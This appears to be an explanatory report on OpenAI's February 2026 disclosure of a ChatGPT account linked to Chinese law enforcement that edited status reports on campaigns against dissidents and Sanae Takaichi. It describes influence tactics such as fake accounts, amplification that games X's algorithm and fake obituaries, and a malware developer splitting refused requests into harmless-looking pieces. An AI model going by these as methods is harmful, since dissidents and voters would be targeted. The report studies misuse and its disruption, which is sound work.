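# ChatGPT's limited role in the Chinese dissident-intimidation network exposed in February 2026

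## What did OpenAI expose in February 2026?

On 25 February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The person had used ChatGPT mainly to edit internal status reports. These described covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, both in China and abroad, that involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts. The user called the campaigns "cyber special operations".

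The evidence comes from a single account, according to CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics*. OpenAI learned of the large network because the account's user, who was connected with it, wanted help with paperwork. Investigators at the company searched the internet for the posts and websites the user had mentioned, found a fair number that matched, and concluded that OpenAI's models did not appear to have produced them.

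### The report and its authors

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is a 35-page document with seven case studies. The Chinese case takes up the final ten pages. Two others cover scams very likely run from Cambodia. One was a fake dating agency that targeted young Indonesian men, and the other was a set of fake law firms that offered to recover scam victims' money. Another case concerns emails, probably from China, that offered paid consulting to US state officials and policy analysts. The remaining three are influence operations. Users in several countries defended a Russian whom Argentina had arrested as an alleged cult leader, a user probably in Russia planted articles in African news outlets, and a third group supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X.

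In those six cases, people mostly wanted text from ChatGPT that they could post or send to a target. The Chinese user mostly wanted better internal documents, so the case reveals far more about an organisation than about ChatGPT's output. In the notice accompanying its report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI also concluded from the case that an operator may use different AI models for different steps of the work.

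OpenAI also gave the Chinese operations no impact score, though it scored the other three influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Two were at the low end of 4, because news sites had carried their articles, and Rybar's was at the top of 3. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, gave what may be the reason in *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, an OpenAI newsletter published the same day. She wrote that audience engagement was limited but that the thing to measure was "institutional capacity," since the user's documents described a standing function of the security services, with teams in the provinces. A scale that measures audience spread is indeed poorly suited to the intimidation of one person, but some of the work was aimed at the general public, and OpenAI could have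 given that part a score, though a low one.

Ben Nimmo briefed reporters on the investigation before publication. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* identifies him as principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team. According to his biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), he co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, then became the first head of investigations at the research firm Graphika, and later led threat intelligence at Meta.

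OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. Its investigators examine how people used ChatGPT, compare that with what they can find on the open internet, ban accounts that broke the rules, and sometimes share their findings with other companies. In the first report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), OpenAI judged that its models offered hackers only "limited, incremental capabilities". *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) says that by October 2025 the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of various kinds, and that people were still adding AI to methods they already had. Later OpenAI reports cover two clusters of accounts that likely originated in China (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, June 2026) and campaigns from Russia and Iran (*Disrupting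 AI-enabled “false front” operations*, October 2026).

Some press accounts were more definite than OpenAI's report about who the user was. In *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, CNN's Lyngaas called the person a law enforcement official who had used ChatGPT "like a diary". OpenAI wrote only of an "individual associated with" law enforcement, which could mean a police officer, a civilian employee or a contractor. It did not name the person, the agency or the province.

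### Influence, repression and two kinds of AI model

A covert influence operation is a campaign that tries to sway or silence people while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI defines the term a little more narrowly. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes attempts "to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who conceal their identity or intentions, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses almost the same words. That definition fits a smear campaign against a foreign politician better than it fits an effort to make one exile stop posting.

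The usual term for the second activity is transnational repression, a state's efforts to silence its critics who live abroad. It can be entirely online, as when fake accounts attack a dissident's posts, or it can involve threats in person and pressure on relatives back home. The banned user's status reports covered both influence operations and repression, which often used the same staff and fake accounts, and Nimmo used both terms when he spoke to reporters. The distinction matters for judging results because a propaganda post fails if nobody reads it, but an abusive message can work even if its target is the only reader.

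The other distinction is between hosted and open-weight models. ChatGPT is hosted, meaning it runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI can see how people use it and can block them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its maker can't see how they use it. The status reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families available in open-weight form.

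OpenAI could restrict this user in two ways. Its model could refuse a particular request, though the user could still make others. OpenAI could also ban the account, which would end all access to the hosted model. Neither measure affects a fake account on X or a model that someone has already downloaded.

### Spamouflage and the 2023 charges

Much of what the user described had precedents on the public record. On 17 April 2023, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a complaint against 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police. According to the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*, the officers were current or former members of a Beijing task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group. Prosecutors alleged that its members created thousands of fake online personas to harass Chinese democracy activists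 and other critics. They also alleged that members sent death threats to one well-known critic under a standing order from headquarters, and used loud music and screaming to drown out a videoconference on countering communism.

The complaint also described the group's office routine. Investigators had obtained a guide that taught new members how to set up fake accounts with temporary email addresses and how to avoid appearing to flood a platform. Headquarters chose the topics. The group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without being detected. A police unit that tracks performance this way needs people to write up the results, so status reports like those of 2026 are unsurprising.

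*Justice Department Charges 40 Chinese Agents in Transnational Repression Scheme* (Schmitz, 2023) gives a higher number of defendants because prosecutors unsealed a second complaint that day. The charges are allegations. The Justice Department believed the 34 officers were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

Four months later, in August 2023, Meta made its own attribution of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network of fake accounts that praised the government and attacked its opponents. Researchers at Graphika, including Nimmo, had first identified the activity in 2019, and analysts had long suspected that its scattered clusters were connected but couldn't prove it (Michigan Public, 2023). *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, by Meta's chief information security officer (Rosen, 2023), announced that the company had removed thousands of accounts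 and Pages, tied activity on more than 50 apps to a single operation, and linked it to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Nimmo, by then at Meta, told reporters that it was the largest known covert influence operation in the world, "though unsuccessful", according to the German broadcaster DW.

OpenAI had found the same network in its own data in 2024. OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024) describes a few accounts that used the company's models to debug code, summarise critics' social media posts, and write comments and articles. Some of the articles accused Japan of polluting the sea with wastewater from the Fukushima nuclear plant. One piece of code was for revealscum.com, a website that listed Chinese people abroad who had criticised the government, with their personal information, under the heading "traitor". OpenAI's models had not written the site's content. AI seemed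 to account for a minority of the network's output, and many of the accounts that posted AI-written comments posted more material that people had apparently written themselves, in unidiomatic English. Hardly anyone read the posts, whether AI-written or not. OpenAI rated the operation 2 on the Breakout Scale, and the only visible views on some posts came from its own investigators.

The website Revealscum.com is the strongest link between this history and the February 2026 case. The banned user claimed that "cyber special operations" teams had built a site exposing more than 20 dissidents and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Revealscum.com used those exact words as its logo. The match makes it likely that the user's "cyber special operations" and Spamouflage overlap, perhaps heavily. OpenAI did not say they were the same operation. It also did not place the user in the 912 group, which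 worked out of Beijing, whereas the user wrote about operators in a province.

Not all these findings are independent confirmations. Nimmo helped identify Spamouflage at Graphika, spoke for Meta when it attributed the network to people in law enforcement, and presented the 2026 case for OpenAI. His knowledge of the network's habits is useful, but much of the record reflects one investigator's judgement. American prosecutors had a different kind of evidence, including internal police instructions, and also traced the network to the Chinese police.

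### Timeline of the case

The dated events in OpenAI's account are few:

- **Mid-October 2025:** The user asks ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refuses.
- **End of October 2025:** The user returns with a status report on what is clearly the same campaign and asks ChatGPT to polish it.
- **28 to 30 November 2025:** OpenAI's investigators record view counts on videos attacking Takaichi and check whether several dissidents' accounts on X are still active.
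- **25 February 2026:** OpenAI publishes its report.

The earliest online activity that OpenAI could match to the user's descriptions of attacks on particular dissidents dates from around mid-2023, about two years before the request about Takaichi.

OpenAI gives no date for the ban, and Baker's newsletter dates it only as "recently". The user was still working with ChatGPT at the end of October, so the ban came sometime in the four months before publication. The November checks don't narrow this down, because investigators can look at public posts before or after they close an account. Without a date, it is hard to judge how quickly OpenAI acted. The user may have lost access in early November, within weeks of the refused request for help smearing a foreign politician, or kept it until February, about four months after the request.

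## What did ChatGPT do for the network?

ChatGPT mostly edited paperwork for the network. OpenAI says the banned user made three kinds of request, and ChatGPT refused the only kind that asked for help running a campaign.

| Request | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit and polish periodic status reports on "cyber special operations" | Repeated; the one dated example is from the end of October 2025 | ChatGPT edited reports |
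| Help draft a report that mentioned 300 operators in the user's province | Unknown | Unknown |
| Help design and refine a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi | Mid-October 2025 | ChatGPT refused |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of reports or reproduce any of ChatGPT's answers. It doesn't explicitly say that ChatGPT polished the report on the Takaichi campaign, only that the user asked it to. But OpenAI does write in its summary that the user "used ChatGPT to edit" status reports in general, and it mentions only one refusal, so ChatGPT very probably polished this report.

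"Help draft" is vaguer than "edit" and could mean turning notes into paragraphs or only finishing a half-written text. Either way, the facts must have come from the user, because ChatGPT had no source for the number of people who worked on influence operations in a Chinese province.

The list may be incomplete. OpenAI often writes that a prompt "described" or "claimed" something without explaining what the user wanted ChatGPT to do. Most of these passages were probably from reports the user wanted edited, but a few could have come with a question or a request for advice. Even so, OpenAI mentions no social media posts, translations, images or code that ChatGPT produced for this user. In the same document, it describes comments, translations and promotional videos generated by users linked to Rybar, so it would presumably have mentioned similar output here.

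### What the editing was worth

OpenAI says the documents included a monthly report in which the user described the AI models that teams in the province had tried. There were also updates on single targets, including one that gave the number of fake accounts that had attacked a pro-Taiwan account on X. Another update said a unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts had drawn more than 300 shares or comments.

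At various times the user also mentioned more than 100 tactics, grouped under themes such as manipulating narratives, applying psychological pressure and exploiting platforms' rules. OpenAI doesn't say whether these came from one document. If the grouping was the user's own, the source may have been a manual rather than a report on finished work.

OpenAI doesn't specify whether "edit and polish" meant correcting grammar, cutting repetition or making modest results sound better. The user probably wrote in Chinese, since OpenAI quotes the key terms in Chinese and the readers were presumably superiors in the Chinese security services. If so, this was an unusual use of a chatbot for an influence operation, because operators often want fluent text in a language they write badly, and an official reporting to a Chinese boss has less need of that help. By contrast, OpenAI judged in its October 2025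 report that a group of Chinese-speaking hackers had benefited mainly from better-written phishing emails and faster routine coding.

The benefits to such an official are a matter of inference. The obvious one is time, because monthly reports and updates on individual targets require a lot of writing. A good report may also help its author's career. American prosecutors said that the 912 group rewarded successful officers, and other Chinese propagandists had already used ChatGPT to write performance reviews for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). Fewer than 0.3 percent of the 50,000 posts in the tally passed 300 shares or comments, and ChatGPT's editing could help an official present such poor results to a superior.

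These benefits go mainly to the person writing the report. Better prose in an internal document doesn't create fake accounts or attract readers to posts. It could help the network indirectly if a unit got more staff or money because of a persuasive report, or if another province could copy a tactic more easily from a clearer manual. Polishing a manual would therefore help the campaigns more than polishing a tally, but there is no evidence that either had such an effect.

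It isn't clear that the user's employer wanted ChatGPT involved. In October 2025, OpenAI described other users with apparent links to the Chinese government and judged their use to be "individual rather than institutional". It made no such judgement about the February case, though the use of a single account fits that pattern. According to the status reports, the teams also used AI for internal documentation, and most of the AI the reports described ran locally. The user may have preferred ChatGPT's writing or found it more convenient.

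### Why a request for editing revealed so much

Such minor help exposed such a large operation because a user has to paste in a report to get it edited. A status report contains whatever its author thought a superior needed to know, including the targets, staff numbers, methods and results. It therefore reveals more than a request for ten comments about a politician, which shows only a target and a point of view.

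In the Rybar case, by contrast, a user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. ChatGPT had supplied finished propaganda, but the tweets contained nothing about staffing or management.

Some of what the user pasted in was useful because it was specific. The status report on Takaichi, for example, contained an odd hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which investigators could search for. Other details would have been almost impossible to find from outside, such as those of an attempt that was reportedly abandoned and would have left little public evidence. According to the user, a Chinese security official had described how operators sent a social media company fake papers from an American county court, hoping it would take something down. The official said they had not seen the attempt through but that it showed potential.

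OpenAI would have received all this even if ChatGPT had refused to edit it, because the text reaches the company's servers before the model answers. But a refusal can discourage a user from sending more. The user stopped for a while after ChatGPT rejected the plan against Takaichi, and might have stopped sending documents altogether if ChatGPT had also refused to edit the reports. It is hard for operators to avoid revealing their work to OpenAI as long as they use its hosted model for office tasks. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another set of users who revealed their security precautions by asking ChatGPT to edit their work reports.

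### Diaries and cyberattacks in the press

Several news outlets described the user's requests accurately. Axios wrote that the user had ChatGPT "continuously edit and polish updates", and CyberScoop reported that the account regularly used it to review and edit reports. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) put the refusal in the headline and mentioned the editing in the text.

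CNN's description of ChatGPT as a diary is more misleading. Lyngaas attributed the comparison to OpenAI and also called the chatbot a "journal" that the user kept to track the network. Neither word is in OpenAI's report on the case, though someone at the company may have said "diary" when briefing reporters. People keep diaries for themselves, but the user's status reports were meant for superiors. The word also implies that ChatGPT held the network's records. The reports were official documents that presumably existed in police files whether or not the user entered them into ChatGPT, so the network would not have lost its records if it had lost the account. The comparison does convey that the user returned regularly and wrote with surprising candour.

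Some trade sites made a worse mistake. HEAL Security's *OpenAI Confirms that Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT to Launch Cyberattacks*, a repost from another site, contradicts its headline a few paragraphs later, where it says the user primarily edited and polished status updates. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Reveals Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT for Cyber Operations* opens with an account that "planned and tracked covert cyberattacks", then answers "No" when it asks whether ChatGPT aided attacks directly. It also quotes OpenAI's report as saying the case "shows industrialized transnational repression from China using AI". That sentence isn't in the report, although Nimmo used the word "industrialized" when he spoke to reporters.

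In February, OpenAI defined the user's term "cyber special operations" as covert influence operations against domestic and foreign adversaries. The term probably caused some of the confusion because it sounds like hacking, and OpenAI had used the label "Cyber Operation" for malware and phishing cases in October 2025. The campaigns may have included some hacking, since the user's updates referred to breaking into dissidents' livestreams, but OpenAI did not connect ChatGPT with it. CyberScoop noted that none of the cases in the February report involved using ChatGPT directly for offensive hacking. An OpenAI official told reporters that the company knew of no automated attacks carried out with ChatGPT, but that several investigations were still open.

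SC Media's *OpenAI: ChatGPT weaponized in Chinese influence campaign* got the type of operation right but overstated the chatbot's part in it. According to its summary, Chinese law enforcement exploited ChatGPT "to deploy influence operations" and later asked it to "generate" status reports. OpenAI said the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports, except for one that the user wanted help drafting. Editing is a smaller role than generating because the model starts from text someone else has written.

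### Why refuse the plan and edit the reports?

ChatGPT rejected a smear campaign but then polished a progress report on it, which seems inconsistent. OpenAI has not explained the difference, but its published rules suggest a reason. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how it wants its models to behave, and the version dated 27 October appeared at about the time the user came back with the report. OpenAI cautions that its released models don't yet fully follow these rules, so the rules are only a guide to what happened.

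Under OpenAI's rules, a model should refuse to help with illicit behaviour, including by making "improvements to user-provided plans". It should also refuse to help manipulate the political views of particular groups, for example by explaining how to turn Indian voters against their current government. A plan to turn the Japanese public against an incoming prime minister, partly through fake accounts, plausibly falls under both rules.

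OpenAI treats editing more leniently. A model may translate, summarise or correct text that the user supplies, even if it would refuse to write some of that text itself. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the material gains little from a tidier version, and that ordinary spell-checkers and translation programs can do the same job. The model must not add harmful content of its own or correct instructions for causing harm. Editing a report on completed work seems to be permitted, because improving its prose doesn't tell anyone what to do next.

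The rules don't settle the matter, though, because the exception for editing doesn't override OpenAI's other policies. A model should refuse when a user indicates illicit intent, and OpenAI lists persecution among the harms that its models should never facilitate. Someone who submits a report on how their colleagues harassed dissidents and targeted their families has revealed a good deal about their intentions, so one can argue that ChatGPT should have refused to edit the reports as well. One can also argue that improving a description of past harassment doesn't harass anyone. Which argument is more convincing depends on whether the paperwork counts as part of the campaign. It probably does in an organisation that sets targets and rewards results, though only as a minor part.

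Even a strict rule would be hard to enforce. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that a meaningful share of harmful activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. After ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code, one Russian-speaking malware developer asked for separate pieces of code with legitimate uses, then probably assembled them elsewhere.

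Status reports only partly fit this description. Polishing a work document is an innocuous request, but these documents named dissidents and described attacks on them. A journalist translating a leaked police file, or a researcher summarising the American complaint against the 912 group, might paste in very similar text, so a filter that blocked any description of state harassment would block them too.

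Information about who is asking, and what they asked before, would resolve many of these cases, but a model often doesn't have it. If the user opened a new conversation at the end of October, ChatGPT may not have had access to the plan it had refused about two weeks earlier. OpenAI's investigators could compare the two requests and see that they concerned the same campaign. The company says it looks for "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions", so ChatGPT may edit several reports before a pattern becomes visible. OpenAI has not said whether the refused plan, the reports or something else first drew its attention to the account.

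## What happened after ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi?

The campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, and its public posts reached almost nobody. About two weeks after the refusal, the banned user returned with a status report on an operation that kept five of the plan's six parts, and OpenAI's investigators found matching posts online. This episode is the closest the case comes to a test of what withholding ChatGPT changes, because the user described what happened after being refused help. But nobody knows how the campaign would have gone with ChatGPT's help.

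### The plan and its trigger

According to OpenAI, the user made the request after Takaichi publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. Taiwan News notes that the region's government has drawn criticism from abroad for restricting the culture and schooling of its Mongol population.

OpenAI doesn't identify the statement. The most likely candidate is a message dated 1 October 2025, China's National Day, that Takaichi sent to a conference in Japan's parliament building marking the centenary of the Inner Mongolian People's Party. Takaichi, who headed a group of Japanese lawmakers supporting the region's Mongols, wrote of her "deep indignation" at continuing oppression by the Chinese Communist Party. The translation is from SMHRIC (2025), a New York group that campaigns on the issue. The same message was also presented at a second event in parliament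 on 9 October. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded that using human rights to vilify China was "doomed to fail".

The user went to ChatGPT about a week after the second event, shortly before Takaichi became prime minister. The better-known quarrel over her remarks on Taiwan began only in November, so it can't have prompted the plan.

The user already had a six-part outline and wanted help turning it into a full plan. The table compares the outline with the later status report and with the posts that OpenAI described.

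| Part of the plan | In the status report? | Matching posts OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi | Yes | Tweets and memes attacking her |
| Criticise her stance on immigration, and send complaints to politicians from fake email accounts in the names of foreign residents | Yes | None |
| Build online pressure over the cost of living, using fake accounts and local internet users | Yes | None |
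| Accuse her of far-right leanings | Yes | A hashtag and several memes |
| Stir up anger about US tariffs, to distract from relations with China | Yes | Memes about Japanese agriculture |
| Spread positive comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia | No | None |

OpenAI lists only the report's topics, so a "yes" doesn't mean that the operators carried out every detail. For example, they may never have sent the emails.

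Most of the plan relied on grievances that Japanese voters might already have and had little to do with Inner Mongolia. The unit seems to have dropped the only part that addressed Takaichi's criticism. OpenAI gives no reason. Someone may have realised that praising conditions in Inner Mongolia would draw attention to the subject, or the author may have left that part out of the report.

The user brought the outline, so the unit already had a target, a list of themes and some of its methods. It lost only whatever ChatGPT would have added, such as sharper arguments for a Japanese audience or a warning that one theme was weak. OpenAI hasn't published the prompt, so it is hard to tell how much work remained.

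Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* misstated this point, reporting that the official had asked ChatGPT "to post and spread negative comments" about her. Posting comments was part of the plan, but the user wanted ChatGPT's advice on it, and there is no sign that anyone expected the chatbot to do the posting.

### What did investigators find online?

The status report claimed that the operation had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support and launched hashtags. Investigators searched for one of these, "right-wing symbiont", and found small numbers of posts using it, starting in late October, on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists.

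Many of the accounts were new. Someone opened a YouTube channel on 27 October, and one Pixiv user posted everything in their gallery on the same day. A Blogspot account that carried the memes also dated from October. One of its memes showed Takaichi pasted into a picture of the head of Issuikai, a Japanese nationalist group, with the claim that the two had met in secret. Another post complained that American beef had "swallowed half of Japan's market". Its title was in Chinese, even though the campaign was aimed at Japanese readers.

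Pixiv listed four of that user's five cartoons as AI-generated. They didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models, so whoever made them probably used another image generator.

In November a second version of the hashtag appeared. It had the same meaning but was more idiomatic Japanese, and the accounts that used it posted the same memes. The YouTube channel used both versions, posting the same video of Takaichi first under an English title, then with the original hashtag on 6 November, and again with the improved one on 18 November. OpenAI concluded that the same operators had probably updated their slogan.

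After Takaichi suggested that Japan could offer military assistance if China attacked Taiwan, the accounts also began criticising her for that in English, although Taiwan had not been part of the October plan. One X account joined in on 19 November with five tweets under the original hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January 2025 that insulted the dissident Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li, and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The operation therefore probably used at least one account that had existed for months before the refusal.

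The match between the status report and these posts is convincing, mainly because of the timing. The user named the hashtag at the end of October, when it had been online for only a few days and hardly anyone had seen it. An outsider who wanted to take credit for other people's work would have had trouble finding it. The user almost certainly had inside knowledge of the campaign, though the match doesn't prove that every account belonged to the user's colleagues.

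### How far did the campaign spread?

None of the posts OpenAI found had significant engagement. By 28 November, no video on the YouTube channel had more than four views. The tweets and Pixiv posts typically had no likes, shares or comments, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views.

These figures leave out a large part of the campaign. By the user's own count, platforms took down almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days, so investigators saw only the accounts that were left. Some of the removed accounts may have done better than the remaining ones, though a few days gives a new account little time to build an audience. The user's count is fairly credible because officials have little reason to invent losses in a report to their superiors, but they might exaggerate them to excuse poor results.

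View counts also measure only the campaign's public posts. OpenAI would have had no way to see whether an influencer agreed to help, or whether a politician's office received complaints that seemed to come from foreign residents. So there is strong evidence that the public posts failed, but none that the rest of the campaign did.

### Did the refusal make any difference?

The refusal didn't stop the campaign. The unit launched it without ChatGPT's advice, and one case is enough to show that it could. The unit also kept most of the campaign's themes, so it doesn't seem to have started over.

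The refusal may have delayed the launch by up to about two weeks, or not at all. The user asked for help in mid-October, and the earliest posts with an exact date are from 27 October. The plan was still a draft, and someone would have had to open accounts and make memes even if ChatGPT had cooperated.

The refusal could also have made the campaign less effective. ChatGPT might have spotted the clumsy hashtag if the user had included it in the plan. But the operators fixed the phrase themselves within about three weeks, and the video with the corrected hashtag had no more than four views ten days after it went up. This is very limited evidence, but it suggests that bad Japanese was a smaller problem than the lack of an audience, which advice on wording would not have fixed.

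OpenAI does not say how many accounts or posts the unit had planned, so the size of the planned campaign cannot be compared with that of the campaign that took place.

It is also unclear what the unit used instead of ChatGPT. Axios, citing OpenAI, reported that the campaign likely ran on locally hosted Chinese models. OpenAI's own report concludes only that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without the company's model. The refusal may have merely sent the user to another chatbot to refine the plan, or it may have denied the user that help without stopping the campaign.

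### Why can't one case settle the question?

Measuring the refusal's effect would require knowing what the same unit would have achieved with ChatGPT's advice, and the known results, including the low view counts, don't show this. If ChatGPT had written an excellent plan and the unit had carried it out through the same new accounts, the posts might still have had single-digit views, and the refusal would have made no difference. But if ChatGPT had suggested a better way to approach Japanese influencers, and one with a large following had agreed to help, the campaign might have reached many thousands of people. In that case, the refusal would have prevented a good deal of harm.

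OpenAI knows what happened after the refusal because the user came back with a status report. It would have received no such report from an operator who gave up, or from one who switched to another model and never returned. The refused plans that OpenAI can follow through to a status report are therefore ones that went ahead, so this case doesn't establish whether refusals usually stop a campaign.

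The case also provides little evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had closed the account in mid-October, because the user could still use ChatGPT for editing after the refusal.

OpenAI could provide better evidence by comparing the draft plan with the status report in more detail, which would show whether the unit improved its methods after the refusal. The platforms could also publish what they know about the accounts they removed. A real comparison would need data on many similar campaigns, with and without a chatbot's help, including those that operators abandoned.

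### Later campaigns against Takaichi

Japanese newspapers and outside researchers have since described much larger campaigns against Takaichi. These offer a rough comparison, though not a controlled one.

Criticism increased after Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan in parliament. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese AI company, analysed 1.1 million social media posts with the Yomiuri newspaper. Its software produced the hypothesis that China had settled on a unified strategy after her remarks and then begun criticising Japan on a large scale. The newspaper checked this with government officials from both countries and with experts. The wave began six days after her remarks, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*. If that is right, the October campaign came before the national push and was probably a smaller, separate effort.

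More fake accounts appeared around the general election of 8 February 2026. The Nikkei newspaper identified about 400 China-linked accounts that spread hashtags such as "Takaichi Sanae, traitor to the people", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*. Many of the posts tied her to the former Unification Church, whose links with her party have been controversial since Shinzo Abe's assassination in 2022. At least 76 percent of the accounts were created in December or later. X had restricted or frozen more than 40 percent of them by 4 February.

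Japan Nexus Intelligence, a Japanese analysis firm, found far more accounts, about 3,000 on X that had all appeared between 19 and 24 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *3,000 Critical Accounts Active Ahead of Japan's General Election*. A thousand posted attacks in Japanese and English, and the other 2,000 shared them. Each account posted very little, which the firm thought was a way to avoid X's spam controls. The Japanese read like a translation, and some hashtags contained the simplified characters used in mainland China.

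A third group of researchers, at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security institute in Washington, found a network of more than 330 accounts on several platforms. FDD's *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026) attributes the network to China partly because the accounts were busiest during Chinese office hours and some connected through X's Android app for China. The network's tactics also resembled those of Spamouflage. Only a small part of the network, 35 X accounts and nine Tumblr channels, was about Takaichi, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the analysis "groundless".

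The three counts may overlap, so their sum could overstate the total. The activity they cover shares weaknesses with the October campaign. Platforms removed or restricted many of the accounts Nikkei found, the Japanese was still awkward in January, and most of the accounts FDD found got little engagement. Nikkei judged that the accounts it found had a limited effect on the election, in which Takaichi's party won more than two-thirds of the seats. These problems seem common in such campaigns, so ChatGPT's refusal is less likely to have caused them in October.

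Some of the later posts reached more people. One tweet that accused Takaichi of belonging to a cult had only two likes but more than 1,000 views, about ten times as many as the most popular Pixiv meme from October. FDD's researchers described how the same network got its posts seen. In a series attacking Donald Trump, the accounts that posted first had almost no followers, but other fake accounts replied and reposted in large numbers so that X's algorithm would show the posts to real users. Six accounts with fewer than ten followers each got nearly 18,000 views this way. A chatbot could write the replies, but the method also requires enough accounts to stay active.

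None of this shows how the October campaign would have gone with ChatGPT's help. The later operators had an election to exploit and a bigger quarrel between China and Japan. They also used AI, including for videos in Nikkei's sample and apparently for images in Japan Nexus Intelligence's. The researchers didn't establish which models the operators used or whether any had refused them, and they didn't connect the accounts to the banned user's province.

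Official confirmation may be slow. In May, The Strategist's *Disinformation is Beijing’s weapon. Japan needs more than fact-checking to counter it* (2026) noted that Japanese agencies had few powers to block such content or publicly blame a foreign state for it. Researchers were still publishing on the election in August, when Osawa Jun of the Nakasone Peace Institute in Tokyo described memes that called Takaichi a militarist and claimed Japan could not win a war over Taiwan, according to IANS's *China expanding influence operations across Indo-Pacific* (2026).

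## How was the rest of the work done?

People seem to have done most of the work. According to the status reports, staff ran the fake accounts, built websites, and pressured critics and their families in person. They also used AI, mainly models that ran on their own machines. The table divides the work by task, based on OpenAI's account of the status reports and, for the website code, its 2024 findings about Spamouflage.

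| Task | Main means | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and profiling critics | Staff | Monitoring, profiling, translation |
| Posting propaganda and abuse | Staff with fake accounts, some influencers | Translation, content creation |
| Getting critics' accounts restricted or hidden | Fake accounts, false complaints | Fake screenshots as "evidence" |
| Exposing personal information | Websites | Help with one site's code in 2023 |
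| Intimidating people in person | Police officers, people posing as American officials | None mentioned |
| Reporting to superiors | Staff | Internal documents, including those that ChatGPT edited |

The last column shows where AI was used, but not how much of each task it did. OpenAI does not report that breakdown.

### How large was the operation?

All the figures come from the banned user, and they don't all measure the same thing. The most quoted figure, 300 operators, comes from the report that the user asked ChatGPT to help draft. It counts operators in one province, who worked on both Chinese and foreign platforms. Other updates mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI concluded that there were at least hundreds of staff across China.

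OpenAI gives a staff number, 300 operators, only for the user's province, so the national total is unknown. If each of mainland China's 31 provincial-level governments had 300, the total would be 9,300. But provinces vary widely in size (Guangdong has more than 30 times the population of Tibet), and equivalent teams elsewhere may do the same job with far fewer people. The true total could be far below 9,300, or above it if the user's province was a small one. It is also unclear whether all 300 worked on these campaigns full time.

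OpenAI ties only the 300 operators to a single province, and the other figures describe the operations in general. The user wrote of thousands of accounts, many of them fake or working under the operation's direction, so some may have belonged to real people who took instructions. These accounts were active on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on more than 300 foreign platforms. Teacher Li's team combined these figures in its *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that 300 operators in a single province used thousands of fake accounts on more than 300 overseas platforms.

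The number of platforms used is a poor measure of activity, since a platform counts even if it received only one post. The unit that reported 50,000 posts averaged roughly 250 on each Western platform it used, probably spread very unevenly.

The user described millions of posts on Chinese networks but only tens of thousands on foreign ones. The work on Chinese networks also included censoring unfavourable comments, which is much easier on platforms that have to obey the Chinese authorities. Foreign coverage concentrated on exiles and the Japanese prime minister, but by volume the operation was mainly domestic.

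The user mentioned at various times that over 100 tactics had been developed, but OpenAI writes of "dozens" when describing what the operations used. These range from burying critical conversations under irrelevant posts to stirring up quarrels among dissidents and targeting their mental health. Some updates also discussed infiltrating Western platforms. American prosecutors have previously accused Chinese officers of recruiting a security engineer at a Western communications company. One campaign could combine many tactics, so the number of tactics doesn't show how many campaigns there were.

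### False stories about dissidents

One prompt described an attempt to harass the dissident Jie Lijian by announcing that he was dead. The user claimed that operators had made a fake obituary and photos of a gravestone and posted them in bulk.

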